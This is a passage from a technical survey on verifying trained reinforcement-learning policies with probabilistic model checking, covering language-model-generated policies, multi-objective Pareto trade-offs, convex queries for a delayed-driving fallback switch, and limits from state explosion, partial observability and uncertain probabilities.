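Each day in the platelet model takes two steps, one for the order and one for the demand, so 200 steps are 100 days. A further check found a probability of 0.015 that the stock runs out without first falling below five units. So in about half of the cases where the stock runs out, staff who watch for low stock would have no warning before that day.

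The sepsis policy matches the best possible survival probability, but this doesn't show that reinforcement learning finds such policies by itself. The network first learned to copy an optimal policy that Storm had computed. During later training, a safety mechanism replaced every suboptimal action with an optimal one.

### Policies written by language models

COOL-MC needs only a choice of action in each state, so the policy doesn't have to be a network trained for the task. In *Verifying Memoryless Sequential Decision-making of Large Language Models*, Gross, Spieker and Gotlieb (2025) let language models choose the actions. Their program sends the model a prompt that describes the state and requests an action, then searches the answer for the action's name. If the answer contains no valid action, the program can use a default. Fixed random seeds ensure that the model always gives the same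 answer in the same state. The result holds only for the model, prompt and seed used, so a differently worded prompt would need a new check.

They tested five small open models, with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters, on one safety property per task:

| Task | Bad outcome | Trained network | Language models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taxi | runs out of fuel | 0 | 0 for two models, 1 for three |
| Frozen Lake | falls into the water | 0.18 | 0 for one model, 0.96 to 0.98 for four |
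| Stock Market | goes bankrupt | 0 | 0 for three models, 0.15 for one, no result for one |

One result is missing because one model, which reasons at length before each answer, did not finish within five hours. On Frozen Lake, which has only 17 states, it took more than four hours, or about 15 minutes per state.

Frozen Lake is a grid of 16 cells in which an agent tries to cross slippery ice without falling into a hole. It moves in the intended direction only a third of the time and otherwise slides sideways. One model, Mistral, never falls in, so judged by this property alone it beats the trained network, which falls in with probability 0.18. But Mistral's chain has only 4 states and 10 transitions, which fits an agent that keeps pushing against the top edge of the grid and slides back and forth along it. It never gets near the goal, which is at least six moves away. For a policy that seriously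 tries to cross, 0.18 is probably as low as the probability of falling in can be, since no policy reaches the goal with a probability above 0.822.

A year later, Gross used language models in a different way, to write the policy network itself. The model gets a description of the MDP, the property and the shape of the network, and writes out every weight as a number. This is possible because a few neurons can express a simple rule. For a whole-number quantity f, such as the fuel level, the expression

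max(0, f − c + 1) − max(0, f − c)

is 1 if f is at least c and 0 otherwise. Each of its two terms is the output of one neuron, and further neurons can combine such tests into a rule like "if fuel is low and the gas station is here, refuel". Storm then checks the network, and if it misses the requirement, the language model gets the result and tries again.

Two models, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Kimi-K3.1-Pro, each wrote three networks for each of these tasks:

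| Task | States in the MDP | Property | Best value of any policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen Lake | 17 | reaches the goal | 0.822 |
| Transporter, a taxi with a small tank | 8,560 | completes two jobs | 1 |
| Stock Market | 14,551 | increases its capital from 5 to 50 | 1 |

All 18 networks came within 0.0001 of the best value on the first attempt. This is far better than the 2025 results, but the models are much newer, and they now plan the whole policy in advance instead of answering one state at a time.

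The networks did less well on properties that the models hadn't been given. All six Transporter networks completed two jobs with probability 1. But when Gross extended the task to three jobs without changing the networks, two of the six completed the third with probability 0. Gross also checked whether the taxi completes both jobs without its fuel falling below 4 units while it carries a passenger. Four networks did so with probability 1 and two with probability 0. When this requirement was part of the instructions, all six new runs produced a network that met it. A policy can therefore have the best possible value for one property and the worst for another, even when a different policy could achieve the best value for both.

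The check has to use the chain because the share of states in which a policy chooses an optimal action does not determine whether it meets a requirement. In one of these runs, the language model edited a network that already met the fuel requirement, to make it agree more often with a list of optimal actions. The share of states with an optimal action rose from 38% to 98%, but the probability of meeting the requirement fell from 1 to 0. A few bad choices on the taxi's usual route are enough to cause this. After one round of feedback from Storm, the network met the requirement again. Two networks for the two-job task chose an optimal action in only 39% of states and still completed both jobs with probability 1, because their mistakes were in states that did not affect the result.

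### What the trade-off adds to passes and failures

When a policy fails a requirement, the chain alone doesn't show whether another policy could have met it. The operator needs the achievable set of the whole MDP to determine that.

Suppose that, in the three-action example, training has produced a policy that chooses a1 and a2 with probability 1/2 each. It reaches P1 with probability 0.5 · 0.6 = 0.3 and P2 with probability 0.5 · 0.8 = 0.4. Three operators with different requirements check this same policy:

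| Thresholds for P1 and P2 | Trained policy (0.3, 0.4) | Best use of the model | What to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 and 0.4 | misses the first | a3 meets both | train again |
| 0.55 and 0.3 | misses the first | no policy meets both | change the requirements or the system |
| 0.25 and 0.35 | meets both | a3 is better on both | accept, or train again for a better result |

The first two operators get the same report, a pass on P2 and a failure on P1, but they should react differently. For the first, a better policy exists, and the front can help find it. If the reward gives the same number of points for either target, the expected score is 1 for a3, 0.8 for a2, 0.6 for a1 and 0.7 for the current policy. Training with that reward should therefore lead to a3, if it works as intended.

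The second operator could train policies for months without success. The only options are to lower one threshold (to 0.54 for P1 or 0.25 for P2) or to change the system, for example by adding a fourth action or making a1 more reliable.

The third operator's policy passes, but a list of passes and failures would not show that a3 raises the first probability, P1, from 0.3 to 0.5 and the second, P2, from 0.4 to 0.5. Two numerical queries find how high each probability can go without lowering the other below its current value. P1 can reach 0.52 while P2 stays at 0.4 or more, and P2 can reach 0.62 while P1 stays at 0.3 or more.

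Comparing each probability with the best value for that property alone is easier but can mislead. The trained policy reaches half of the best value on each target, 0.3 out of 0.6 and 0.4 out of 0.8. Action a3 also falls short on both, with 0.5 out of 0.6 and 0.5 out of 0.8, but it is on the Pareto front, so no policy can improve one value without lowering the other. An operator who sees only the separate best values can't tell that the trained policy, unlike a3, can be improved on both targets at once.

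Before training again, an operator who wants a deterministic, memoryless network should also check that such a policy can meet the thresholds, as a3 does here.

### Published studies check one property at a time

None of the studies of trained policies above appears to compare a policy with the Pareto front. They check the properties one by one and at most compare each result with the best value for that property alone. Gross calls the best and worst such values for sepsis treatment a "calibration framework" for trained policies. The survey by Marzari and colleagues sorts verification methods by type, by whether they cover one decision or many, and by the strength of the guarantee. It has no category for whether several requirements can be met together. The comparison may have been made elsewhere, but it doesn't seem to be common practice.

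It would probably have been feasible for these three models. In the bridge study, all four best values are 0, and a bridge that fails or becomes critical is also in poor condition on the model's scale. So the only open question is whether one policy can both keep every bridge out of poor condition and never use up the budget. An ordinary query for the highest probability of doing both would answer this, because requiring probability 1 for both together is equivalent to requiring it for each separately.

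The platelet study shows that a policy can be the best possible for one property and bad for another. A policy that never orders anything has no chance of filling the store, but it soon runs out of platelets. Even so, the two properties probably conflict very little. The store counts as full at exactly 30 units, and the model doesn't allow orders that would take the stock above 30. A policy that always stops at 29 therefore never fills the store, and having one unit less should hardly affect the risk of running out. If so, the trained policy's 2.9% and 1.1% result mostly from imperfect training, not from a compromise between the two risks.

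One of Gross's experiments suggests the same thing. When Gross replaced every order of 14 units with an order of 6, the probability of running out fell from 0.029 to 0.0287, and the probability of a full store fell from 0.0105 to 0.0103. The differences are tiny, and the first may be due to rounding. If both are real, this crude edit reduced both probabilities, so the original policy can't be on the Pareto front.

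A full store is also a poor measure of waste, because platelets can expire even when the store is half empty. A blood bank has to trade off running out of platelets against throwing them away, so the expected number of expired units would be a better second property. The MDP's 1.7 million states should not rule out such a query, since the weighted-sum method approximated a whole Pareto front for a larger model in 2012.

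The sepsis model would be the easiest of the three. It has 717 states and 25 actions, so the linear program would have about 18,000 variables. Among all policies, the probability that a patient survives without ever having severe organ failure ranges from 0.299 to 0.467, but Gross doesn't report where the trained policy lies in that range. In some states, several treatments are equally good for survival, and the safety mechanism picked among them at random. A numerical query could find the policy with the highest chance of survival without severe organ failure among those that keep overall survival at 0.875.

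For larger models, the comparison may be infeasible even when checking a single policy is feasible, because the front depends on the whole MDP. Checking several trained policies can then give part of the answer. Each policy gives a point in the achievable set, and so does every mixture of them. If one trained network corresponds to the mixture of a1 and a2 and another to a3, two checks can show that the second is better on both targets. But no number of such checks can show that 0.55 and 0.3 are unachievable, because that would require ruling out every policy, including those nobody has trained.

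## Optimising the choices left open around a trained controller

Once a trained network's policy is fixed, a multi-objective query has no choices left to optimise. But many networks are one component of a larger system, whose designer must still decide, for example, when another controller should take over or which of several trained skills a robot should use next. An MDP can model these decisions as actions and the network's behaviour as transition probabilities. A policy for this MDP is then a rule for making the decisions.

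Kwiatkowska and colleagues show a Pareto front of this kind for a mobile robot following a given route. The open choice is how the robot works out its position along the way, and the trade-off is between avoiding collisions, reaching the target and saving energy.

### A switch for delayed driving decisions

Su, Robinson and colleagues (2026) study backup arrangements for trained controllers that have to act in real time. Their neural network drives a simulated car on a highway, using the positions and speeds of nearby vehicles to set acceleration and steering. During training, the simulator paused while the network computed its next action, but real traffic keeps moving. When they let the traffic move during a fixed delay, the probability of a lane departure rose from 0.0001 to 0.23 for a delay of 0.2 seconds and to 0.54 for 0.3 seconds.

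They leave the network as it is and add two simple rule-based controllers, plus a switch that hands over to one of them when an observation arrives late. The switch has four settings:

| Setting | Hands over after | Fallback controller |
|---|---|---|
| C1 | 0.1 s | 1 |
| C2 | 0.1 s | 2 |
| C3 | 0.2 s | 1 |
| C4 | 0.2 s | 2 |

The switch can change its setting from one round to the next and can choose it at random. The designer has to decide how.

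Su and colleagues first describe the switch as a timed automaton, a diagram of states and transitions with clocks that run continuously and can restart from zero. One round works like this:

1. The switch picks a setting and waits for the next observation.
2. If the observation arrives before the time limit, the switch calls the network.
3. If the clock reaches the limit first, the switch calls the fallback controller once the observation arrives.
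4. The fallback controller keeps control for a minimum number of calls, and then until conditions allow it to hand back.
5. The clock restarts for the next round.

Other small automata run alongside this one. They count the steps and record whether the car is in its lane, how many seconds it is behind the vehicle ahead (its headway) and how soon the two would collide.

### From clocks to probabilities

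A timed automaton normally has infinitely many states because its clocks can take any real value. Su and colleagues get a finite MDP by turning the designer's options into actions and each clock or road condition that determines the next step into a chance event. For example, "the observation arrives within 0.1 seconds" becomes a probabilistic transition, and the model no longer includes the clock.

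The resulting MDP needs 20 probabilities, five for each setting: the probabilities that the delay exceeds the limit, that the fallback controller hands back control, that the headway is short, that a collision is close, and that the car is in its lane.

The four delay probabilities come from assuming that delays roughly follow an exponential distribution with a mean of 0.2 seconds. (If they followed it exactly, they would exceed 0.1 seconds in 61% of rounds and 0.2 seconds in 37%.) Su and colleagues got the other 16 by running the real network and the fallback controllers in simulations and counting how often each transition happened. So unlike COOL-MC, this method reduces the network to a few measured frequencies.

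In the published model, these frequencies depend only on the setting. The probability of a short headway is the same whether the network or the fallback controller acted last, and whether or not the headway was short one step earlier. Real traffic doesn't behave this way. The model may still predict averages well for a switch that stays on one setting, but it is probably less reliable for a policy that changes settings often.

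To see how much errors in the probabilities matter, Su and colleagues raised and lowered each probability by up to 15%, one at a time. The median results stayed close to the original ones. This test doesn't show what happens if several probabilities are wrong at once.

### Hard limits and soft targets

The operator of such a car has hard requirements, which the system must meet, and soft objectives, which it can trade against each other. A numerical query handles this only if there is a single soft objective. Su and colleagues introduce the convex query for cases with several:

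minimise ℓ(x) over all achievable x with l ≤ x ≤ u.

Here x is the list of values that a policy achieves, l and u are the hard limits, and ℓ measures how bad a combination of values is. The function ℓ must be convex, meaning that its value at a weighted average of two points is never above the same weighted average of its values at those points. The squared distance from a target is a common choice.

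Suppose the operator in the three-action example aims for probabilities of 0.6 for P1 and 0.8 for P2, the best value for each alone. No policy achieves both. The achievable point closest to this aim in squared distance is about (0.44, 0.54), from a policy that takes a3 with probability 0.88 and a2 otherwise. If the operator also requires at least 0.5 for P1, the best point becomes (0.5, 0.5), from a policy that always takes a3.

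The algorithm builds on the weighted-sum method, which encloses the achievable set between known points and limiting lines. In each round, it finds the ideal point, which has the best value of ℓ among the points that satisfy both the lines and the hard limits. This point may not be achievable, so the algorithm also finds the mixture of known policies nearest to it. The direction from the mixture to the ideal point gives the weights for the next round. The algorithm stops when the mixture meets the hard limits and its value of ℓ is within a chosen ε of the ideal point's value. If the lines rule out every point within the hard limits, no policy can meet those limits.

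### Results for the driving switch

The driving model tracks four quantities, all of which should be low. The controller cost is 1 for each step under the network and 2 for each step under a fallback controller. The other three are the share of steps with a collision less than 14.5 seconds away, the share with a headway below 3.97 seconds, and the share with the car out of its lane. Su and colleagues took the two time cut-offs from the network's driving with an average delay of 0.2 seconds, so the network alone scores 0.1 for close collisions and 0.5 for short headway.

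| Policy | Controller cost | Collision close | Headway short | Out of lane |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C1 | 1.849 | 0.068 | 0.316 | 0.164 |
| C2 | 1.933 | 0.031 | 0.186 | 0.175 |
| C3 | 1.889 | 0.066 | 0.313 | 0.164 |
| C4 | 1.934 | 0.031 | 0.191 | 0.175 |
| Equal mix of all four | 1.912 | 0.048 | 0.248 | 0.170 |
| Result of the convex query | 1.90 | 0.040 | 0.219 | 0.172 |

The average of 1.849 in the cost column means that a fallback controller, rather than the network, is in control on about 85% of steps. No policy in the model has a lower cost.

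The main conflict is between the two fallback controllers. Controller 2 keeps a greater distance but has a higher cost and leaves the lane slightly more often. An achievability query found a policy that meets limits of 2.0 on cost, 0.04 on close collisions, and 0.23 and 0.174 on the other two quantities. The tighter limits of 1.9, 0.035, 0.22 and 0.169 were unachievable. A switch that mixes the two controllers would have to use Controller 1 at least 39% of the time to keep the cost at 1.9, but at most 11% of the time to keep close collisions at 0.035.

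Su and colleagues then used a convex query to find the policy with the smallest mean squared distance from these unachievable limits. Three of the four values match a policy that uses C1 about a quarter of the time and C2 otherwise. That policy's cost would be 1.91, so the reported 1.9 is probably rounded. They report no hard limits for this query, so the driving study tests only the soft part of the method.

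They also ran the optimised policy in the simulator with different average delays:

| Average delay | Time to collision, network alone | Time to collision, with switch | Lane departures, network alone | Lane departures, with switch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 s | 17.6 s | 17.3 s | 0.006 | 0.041 |
| 0.2 s | 14.5 s | 23.7 s | 0.115 | 0.172 |
| 0.3 s | 12.7 s | 37.7 s | 0.285 | 0.357 |

(The times are 10th percentiles, so the car was closer to a collision than this in 10% of cases.)

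At 0.2 seconds, the simulated shares agree with the model's predictions to within 0.001. This agreement is encouraging, but most of the model's probabilities came from the same simulator.

With longer delays, the switch keeps the car much further from a collision. But it makes lane departures more frequent at every delay, even though Su and colleagues treat avoiding them as a hard requirement. At 0.2 seconds, the lowest share of steps out of lane that any policy in the model can achieve is 0.164, compared with 0.115 for the network alone. The model has no setting that never hands control to a fallback controller, and the fallback controllers consider only headway and time to collision. A query can only find the best use of the options in the model, so the designer would have to add a fallback controller that is better at staying in lane.

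Su and colleagues consider the optimised policy a better trade-off than the equal mix at every delay except 0.1 seconds. It keeps a greater distance, but it has slightly more lane departures at every delay they tested, so someone who cares most about avoiding lane departures would choose the equal mix.

### The speed of MOPMC

Su and colleagues implemented the convex query in a new tool, MOPMC, which reads models in PRISM's language and can run on a graphics processor (GPU). Convex queries are not available in Storm or PRISM, so they compared the tools on achievability queries, with a limit of 1,000 seconds:

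| Model | Storm | PRISM | MOPMC without GPU | MOPMC with GPU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Driving switch, 1,920,297 states | 20.9 s | 95.9 s | 40.4 s | 16.2 s |
| Team formation, 907,993 states, 2 objectives | 5.6 s | timeout | 5.2 s | 5.4 s |
| Team formation, 907,993 states, 10 objectives | timeout | timeout | 16.0 s | 12.8 s |
| Test model, 9 objectives | 150.8 s | 2.7 s | 0.8 s | 0.4 s |
| Test model, 100 objectives | timeout | 49.7 s | 7.8 s | 2.2 s |

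On the driving model, MOPMC is only about 1.3 times as fast as Storm, and without the GPU it takes nearly twice as long. Its advantage is much greater with many objectives, because it can compute a policy's values for them in parallel.

Convex queries take longer. On the largest driving model, one took 92 seconds with the GPU and 741 seconds without it. Some runs on smaller models stopped only because they reached the 200-round limit, so their answers may not be within ε of the best value. The proof of that bound also assumes that every point is exact, but MOPMC approximates the points by value iteration.

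### Restricting what a learner may do

Model checking can also come before training. In *Assured Reinforcement Learning with Formally Verified Abstract Policies*, Mason, Calinescu and colleagues (2017) first check a rough plan and then let an agent learn the details within it.

In one of Mason and colleagues' two tests, an agent has to collect flags in a building and get to the exit. Security cameras cover some of the doorways, and the mission ends if one detects the agent. The owners want the agent to reach the exit with probability at least 0.75 and to collect more than two flags on average. Mason and colleagues build an abstract MDP in which each room is a single location and each action is a move to a neighbouring room. This MDP has 448 states, while the full problem has 14,976.

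They generated 10,000 abstract policies at random and checked each with PRISM. Only 14 met both requirements. They picked three from those with the best trade-offs and, when training with one of them, blocked any action that contradicted it. For instance, if the abstract policy never enters room A, the agent can't step through its door. The agent still has to learn where the flags are and which part of each doorway the camera sees least well.

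| Abstract policy | Training runs | Probability of reaching the exit | Expected reward (mostly for flags) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20,000,000 | 0.72 | 4.01 |
| A | 100,000 | 0.90 | 2.85 |
| B | 100,000 | 0.81 | 3.62 |
| C | 100,000 | 0.78 | 4.50 |

All three restricted agents met the requirements. With policy C, the agent was safer and more successful than the unrestricted one after a 200th of the training, so the restriction probably made the problem easier to learn.

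The search was crude, since there are about 4 × 10⁹⁹ possible abstract policies. A model with 448 states is tiny for multi-objective model checking, so a query over all policies would probably have been feasible and might have found better trade-offs.

The guarantee depends on how well the agent learns. In the abstract model, the agent crosses each doorway where the camera is least likely to detect it, and at one door the probability of detection there is 0.06. An agent that hasn't yet learned to do this may cross in full view, where the probability is 0.18. The restriction therefore doesn't ensure that the agent meets the requirements during training. *An Abstraction-based Method to Check Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement-Learning Behaviors* (2021) extends the approach to teams of agents and aims to provide that assurance with a shield, a program that checks each action against the abstract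 policy before the agent carries it out.

*Evolutionary-Guided Synthesis of Verified Pareto-Optimal MDP Policies* (Gerasimou, Cámara and colleagues, 2022) replaces random search with an evolutionary algorithm, which repeatedly selects the most promising policies and varies them. The researchers wanted to combine several hard limits with several objectives and still see the whole trade-off. They report that existing methods could handle limits with one objective, or up to three objectives without limits. Their tool, EvoPoli, approximates the Pareto front for any combination of limits and objectives, but an evolutionary search can't prove that no better policy exists.

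### Planning over trained skills

Another approach is to train several networks, each for a short task, and leave their order of use open. *Combining Multi-Objective Planning with Reinforcement Learning to Solve Complex Tasks* (van Rijn, 2023) does this for an agent that moves through a grid of rooms with randomly moving obstacles. Each network learns one subtask, such as getting from one door to another, and has an estimated success probability and an expected number of steps. A planning algorithm then finds all sequences of subtasks that complete the overall task and are Pareto-optimal for these two values.

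Optimising the open choices is most useful when a task can be completed in more than one way. In one example, the agent can go to either a green or a purple square. The route to the purple square is shorter, but the route to the green one avoids a room with two obstacles. In tests, van Rijn's approach had a higher success probability than two other learning methods but needed slightly more steps. The success probability is within 5% of the calculated value with 90% confidence, and the confidence for the number of steps is 84%.

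In *Synthesis of Hierarchical Controllers Based on Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies*, Delgrange, Avni and colleagues (2024) model the high-level choice as an MDP. For each room, they train networks to guide the agent safely to a particular exit, and they learn a small model of the room with a statistical guarantee on its accuracy. The planner uses these models to choose an exit in every room. In their test, a single network never learned to reach a distant target, even with extra rewards to guide it, while the combined controller reached it with high probability. They optimise only one property, reaching the target without entering a bad state. Since the planner already works on an MDP, adding energy or time as objectives looks straightforward.

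Such planning can also continue while a robot is in use. Kwiatkowska and colleagues describe robots whose control software reruns multi-objective model checking as their map of the surroundings changes.

### Choosing a point on the front

All of these methods leave someone to decide which trade-off to accept. Mason and colleagues have the user pick one of the abstract policies, and Gerasimou and colleagues leave the choice to "decision-makers". One objection is that making this choice is the hard part of the problem, and the computation can't do it. Going from policy A to policy C in the flag mission raises the expected reward by 1.65 and lowers the probability of reaching the exit by 0.12. Whether that is worthwhile depends on what the robot costs and what the flags are for, and neither is in the model.

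The gains and losses may also fall on different people. Mason and colleagues' other test uses a system that helps someone with dementia wash their hands. It can give voice prompts, which may distress the person, or call a caregiver. Moving from one end of the selected policies to the other lowers the distress score from 2.17 to 1.38 but raises the probability of a call from 0.08 to 0.17. The front can't show how much extra work for the caregiver is fair.

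A convex query returns a single policy, so it may seem to avoid the problem, but the choice is then in the function ℓ. In the three-action example, three reasonable functions give three different answers:

| What the operator minimises or maximises | Best point |
|---|---|
| Smallest squared distance from (0.6, 0.8) | (0.44, 0.54) |
| Smallest value for the larger of the two shortfalls | (0.375, 0.575) |
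| Largest sum of the two probabilities | (0.5, 0.5) |

The driving query has the same issue. Its mean squared error gives a miss of 0.01 on lane departures the same weight as one on short headway. Few drivers would consider the two equally bad, but they would have to choose different weights to get a different policy.

People should look at the front before choosing, if possible, so they can see how much of one objective they must give up to improve another. This is practical with two or three objectives, but with ten or more the front can take too long to compute and is hard to display. An operator can still try several functions and compare the resulting policies.

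People may also be unsure of their own preferences. *Multi-Objective Controller Synthesis with Uncertain Human Preferences* (Chen, Boggess and colleagues) lets each weight be a range instead of a number. In its example, a rescue robot can take a short route, with an expected 6.66 blocks and 1.12 fire zones, or a longer one with 8.89 blocks and no fire. The user's weight for distance lies between 0.2 and 0.5, and the remaining weight goes to avoiding fire. The short route is better if the weight for distance is above about 0.33, so the user's range doesn't determine which route is better.

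Chen and colleagues therefore compute a set of allowed actions for each state, which in this case keeps both routes open, so the robot can change its route if a fire spreads. Any policy that uses only allowed actions keeps each objective within the range of values that the user's weights imply. But this guarantee covers each objective separately, so in other models it could allow a policy at the bad end of both ranges. The computation took 44 seconds for a model with 113,901 states, but found no solution within an hour for a model of team formation with only 12,475.

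They also asked 100 people for their preferences about a robot's route in four ways, such as entering weights directly or comparing pairs of routes. Each participant then saw a route based on their answers next to an arbitrary one that conflicted with them. Participants preferred the route based on their answers 63% of the time, significantly more than chance. But they chose the conflicting route in more than a third of the comparisons, which is a good reason to show people the actual options before fixing the weights.

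## What an exact result about the model does not guarantee

Suppose a model checker computes that a delivery robot's trained policy collides with probability 0.01. Even without numerical errors, this figure applies only to the policy in the MDP. The real robot may collide more often if the MDP leaves out something about the building, the sensors or the people walking around. Further calculation on the same MDP cannot reveal the difference.

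### Models that are too large

A model checker needs a finite model and enough memory to store it. A robot on a grid of 400 cells with 100 battery levels has 40,000 states. Each pedestrian in the model multiplies that number by 400, because the pedestrian could be in any cell.

| Pedestrians | States | Memory for one 8-byte number per state |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40,000 | 320 KB |
| 1 | 16 million | 128 MB |
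| 2 | 6.4 billion | 51 GB |
| 3 | 2.56 trillion | 20 TB |

This growth is known as state-space explosion. Doubling a computer's memory doesn't make room for even one more pedestrian. Building only the states that the policy visits may not help much either, because the pedestrians move randomly and can end up almost anywhere. Marzari and colleagues note that combining the MDP with an automaton for a temporal property can also make it exponentially larger.

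The simplest remedy is to leave some quantities out of the model. *Verification and External Parameter Inference for Stochastic World Models* (Calinescu, Getir Yaman and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a server. A model for studying its response time must include the length of the request queue but not the amount of storage space. The omitted quantity may matter after all, for instance if a nearly full disk slows the server down.

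Another remedy is to merge similar states. Suppose two positions in a corridor have collision probabilities of 0.01 and 0.03 for the next step. A merged state with the average, 0.02, would be wrong for both and could hide a violation. It is safer to keep both possibilities. *Property-driven Causal Abstractions for Markov Decision Processes* (2026) does this with a stochastic game. In each merged state, one player picks one of the original states, and the other then picks an action available there.

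Solving this game twice gives bounds on the highest probability of reaching a goal. The result is a lower bound when the first player works against the second, and an upper bound when the two cooperate. If both bounds are on the same side of the threshold, the verdict also holds for the original model. Otherwise, the model checker has to split some merged states and repeat the analysis.

### Learned models of continuous environments

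A real robot's position and speed vary continuously, so there is no finite list of its states. One option is to train a neural network that sorts observations into finitely many abstract states, and to learn the transition probabilities between them from runs. Delgrange (2026), in *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably*, points to research that also measures how much such a model differs from the environment.

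Small errors in the learned model can add up over many steps. Suppose that the policy uses only the abstract state and that, in every real situation, the learned probability of any set of next states is within ε of the true one. The learned model and the environment then behave differently with probability at most ε per step, so the probability of any event over k steps differs between them by at most kε.

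With an error per step of ε = 0.0005, the collision probability over 200 steps can differ between the model and the real system by as much as 0.1. A probability of 0.02 in the model then proves only that the real one is at most 0.12. To prove that it is at most 0.03, the error per step would have to be below 0.00005.

The bound still holds if ε is only the average error over the situations that arise under the policy. This average is easier to estimate, but it applies only to that policy. Delgrange describes a warehouse robot that trains mostly in the main corridor and then finds a shortcut. The learned model predicts the shortcut is safe because the robot has rarely been there and has never seen the forklifts that use it.

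According to Delgrange, current error estimates are conservative and often assume that the data will keep the same distribution or already cover every state. Delgrange proposes updating the estimates while the robot is working and marking poorly explored routes as uncertified. This is a research agenda, so no finished tool does it yet.

### Hidden information and memory

A policy for an MDP can use the entire state, but a robot has only the information its sensors detect. A partially observable MDP (POMDP) models this limit by assigning each state an observation and requiring the policy to choose actions from the observations alone.

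*Synthesizing POMDP Policies* (Chakraborty, Majumdar and colleagues, 2026) describes a robot on a grid of 12 cells that must never enter certain cells. It sees only the colour of its current cell, and several cells share each colour. A move works with probability 0.9 and otherwise leaves the robot where it is. One policy moves right three times and then goes up and down between two safe cells. The probability that all three moves right succeed is 0.9³, or 0.729.

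A robot that could see its exact position would keep moving right until it arrived, so it would stay safe with probability 1. A model checker that treats the grid as an ordinary MDP therefore returns 1, but a robot that sees only colours cannot rely on that result.

If no policy for the full MDP meets the thresholds in an achievability query, no policy limited to the robot's observations does either, because every such policy is also a policy for the full MDP. But a "yes" may not carry over to the robot, since the policy that meets the thresholds may use information the robot doesn't have. For the same reason, a network with poor sensors may be unable to reach the Pareto front, however well it is trained.

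Checking one fixed, memoryless network is still straightforward. The chain tracks the full state, while the network receives only the observation. But the modeller must include sensor errors. Calinescu and colleagues do this for a robot that helps people put on a coat. A classifier predicts whether the person is comfortable, and the robot then chooses to dress them slowly or fast. The model stores both the person's true condition and the classifier's prediction.

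Policies with memory are harder to check. If the action can depend on the whole history, the chain needs a separate state for every history, and there are infinitely many. A controller with a few memory states only multiplies the size of the model. The controller for the coloured grid has four memory states, so its chain has at most 4 · 12 = 48 states. But a recurrent neural network carries a long list of numbers from step to step. Even 64 numbers, each either 0 or 1, could take about 1.8 × 10¹⁹ combinations.

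One solution is to deploy a small controller instead of the large policy. Chakraborty and colleagues query a sampling-based planner for its actions after various histories and build a small controller that chooses the same actions. Storm then checks the controller. If the controller fails, their algorithm looks for a point where its actions differ from the planner's and uses the difference to improve the controller. The guarantee covers the controller that will run, so the planner doesn't have to be reliable. The search may never end, though, because no algorithm can always decide whether a POMDP has a policy that stays safe with a probability above a given threshold.

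### Small errors in the probabilities

Suppose a machine in the model fails with probability 0.001 at each step. Its probability of failing within 1,000 steps is then 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or 0.632, which satisfies a limit of 0.65. If the model is off by 0.0002 and the true probability per step is 0.0012, the probability of failing within 1,000 steps is 0.699, which exceeds the limit.

Ruling out such an error takes a lot of data. If an engineer observes 100 failures in 100,000 steps, the 95% confidence range for the probability per step is roughly 0.0008 to 0.0012. The probability of a failure within 1,000 steps could then be anywhere from 0.551 to 0.699.

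*Robust Probabilistic Temporal Logics* (2023) points out that exact transition probabilities are often impossible to determine and that verdicts are often highly sensitive to them. The probabilities can also change after someone measures them. The dressing robot's chance of picking up the coat, for example, depends on the lighting and the position of the peg, so a figure measured in the laboratory may be wrong in a home.

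### Ranges instead of single probabilities

An interval MDP replaces each transition probability with a range. PRISM users write these ranges in the form `[0.05,0.15]`, according to *Tools at the Frontiers of Quantitative Verification*. PRISM then checks whether the property holds for all values in the ranges. Storm also supports interval MDPs, as well as POMDPs, according to the tutorial by Volk and colleagues.

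The method is a variant of value iteration. In each round, the model checker finds the worst probabilities that the ranges allow for each action. It then picks the action with the best value under those probabilities.

In the earlier task example, the safe procedure succeeds with probability 0.3, fails with probability 0.1 and returns to the start with probability 0.6, so always choosing it eventually succeeds with probability 0.3 / (1 − 0.6) = 0.75. Suppose each of the three probabilities could be wrong by up to 0.05. In the worst case, they are 0.25, 0.15 and 0.6, and the chance of eventual success falls to 0.625. In the best case, they are 0.35, 0.05 and 0.6, and it rises to 0.875. A requirement of at least 0.6 therefore holds despite these errors, but a requirement of at least 0.7 might not.

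With several requirements, the aim is a single policy that meets all of them for every value in the ranges. Hahn, Hashemi and colleagues (2017), in *Multi-objective Robust Strategy Synthesis for Interval Markov Decision Processes*, prove that this problem is PSPACE-hard and approximate the Pareto front with value iteration. If the probabilities in the three-action example are uncertain by 0.05, the actions guarantee the following:

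| Action | Range for P1 | Range for P2 | Guaranteed values |
|---|---|---|---|
| a1 | 0.55 to 0.65 | 0 | (0.55, 0) |
| a2 | 0 | 0.75 to 0.85 | (0, 0.75) |
| a3 | 0.45 to 0.55 | 0.45 to 0.55 | (0.45, 0.45) |

The front moves inwards. Action a3 still guarantees thresholds of 0.4 and 0.4 but no longer guarantees 0.5 and 0.5, which it used to meet exactly.

The two values that a3 guarantees never occur together, because its probabilities always add up to 1. When one is 0.45, the other is 0.55. The policy has to meet its requirements in both cases, so each property has its own worst case. This complicates the weighted-sum method, because with a weight of 1 for each target, a3 scores 1 whatever the true probabilities are, although its guaranteed values add up to only 0.9.

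A "no" is also weaker than before, because it only rules out a policy that works for all values in the ranges. There may still be one that works for the true values. For example, thresholds of 0.5 and 0.5 are achievable if a3's true probability of reaching each target is 0.5, and only better data can show whether it is. Thresholds of 0.6 and 0.6 are unachievable for every value in the ranges, because no action's probabilities add up to more than 1.

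Interval MDPs can be too pessimistic because they let every probability take its worst value independently. Real errors are often linked. For example, a wet floor affects all of a robot's moves in the same way. It may then be better to check a family of complete MDPs, such as one for a wet floor and one for a dry floor.

*Policies Grow on Trees* (Andriushchenko, Češka and colleagues, 2024) does this for a single property. In its example, a robot brings coffee to a desk in a room with a chair, and it sees where the chair is when it enters. The manufacturer wants a 99% success rate for every chair position. The algorithm solves a game in which an opponent can switch to a different MDP in the family at every step. A policy that succeeds against this opponent works for the whole family. If no such policy exists, the algorithm splits the family and tries again on each part.

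On one benchmark, this approach took less than 30 minutes to find 246 policies that together cover 94 million MDPs. Solving the MDPs one at a time covered only 3.7% of them in 24 hours. However, choosing the right policy from the 246 requires the robot to know which MDP it is in. If it doesn't, it needs a single policy that works for all of them, and deciding whether a memoryless one exists is NP-complete.

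### Requirements that miss the point

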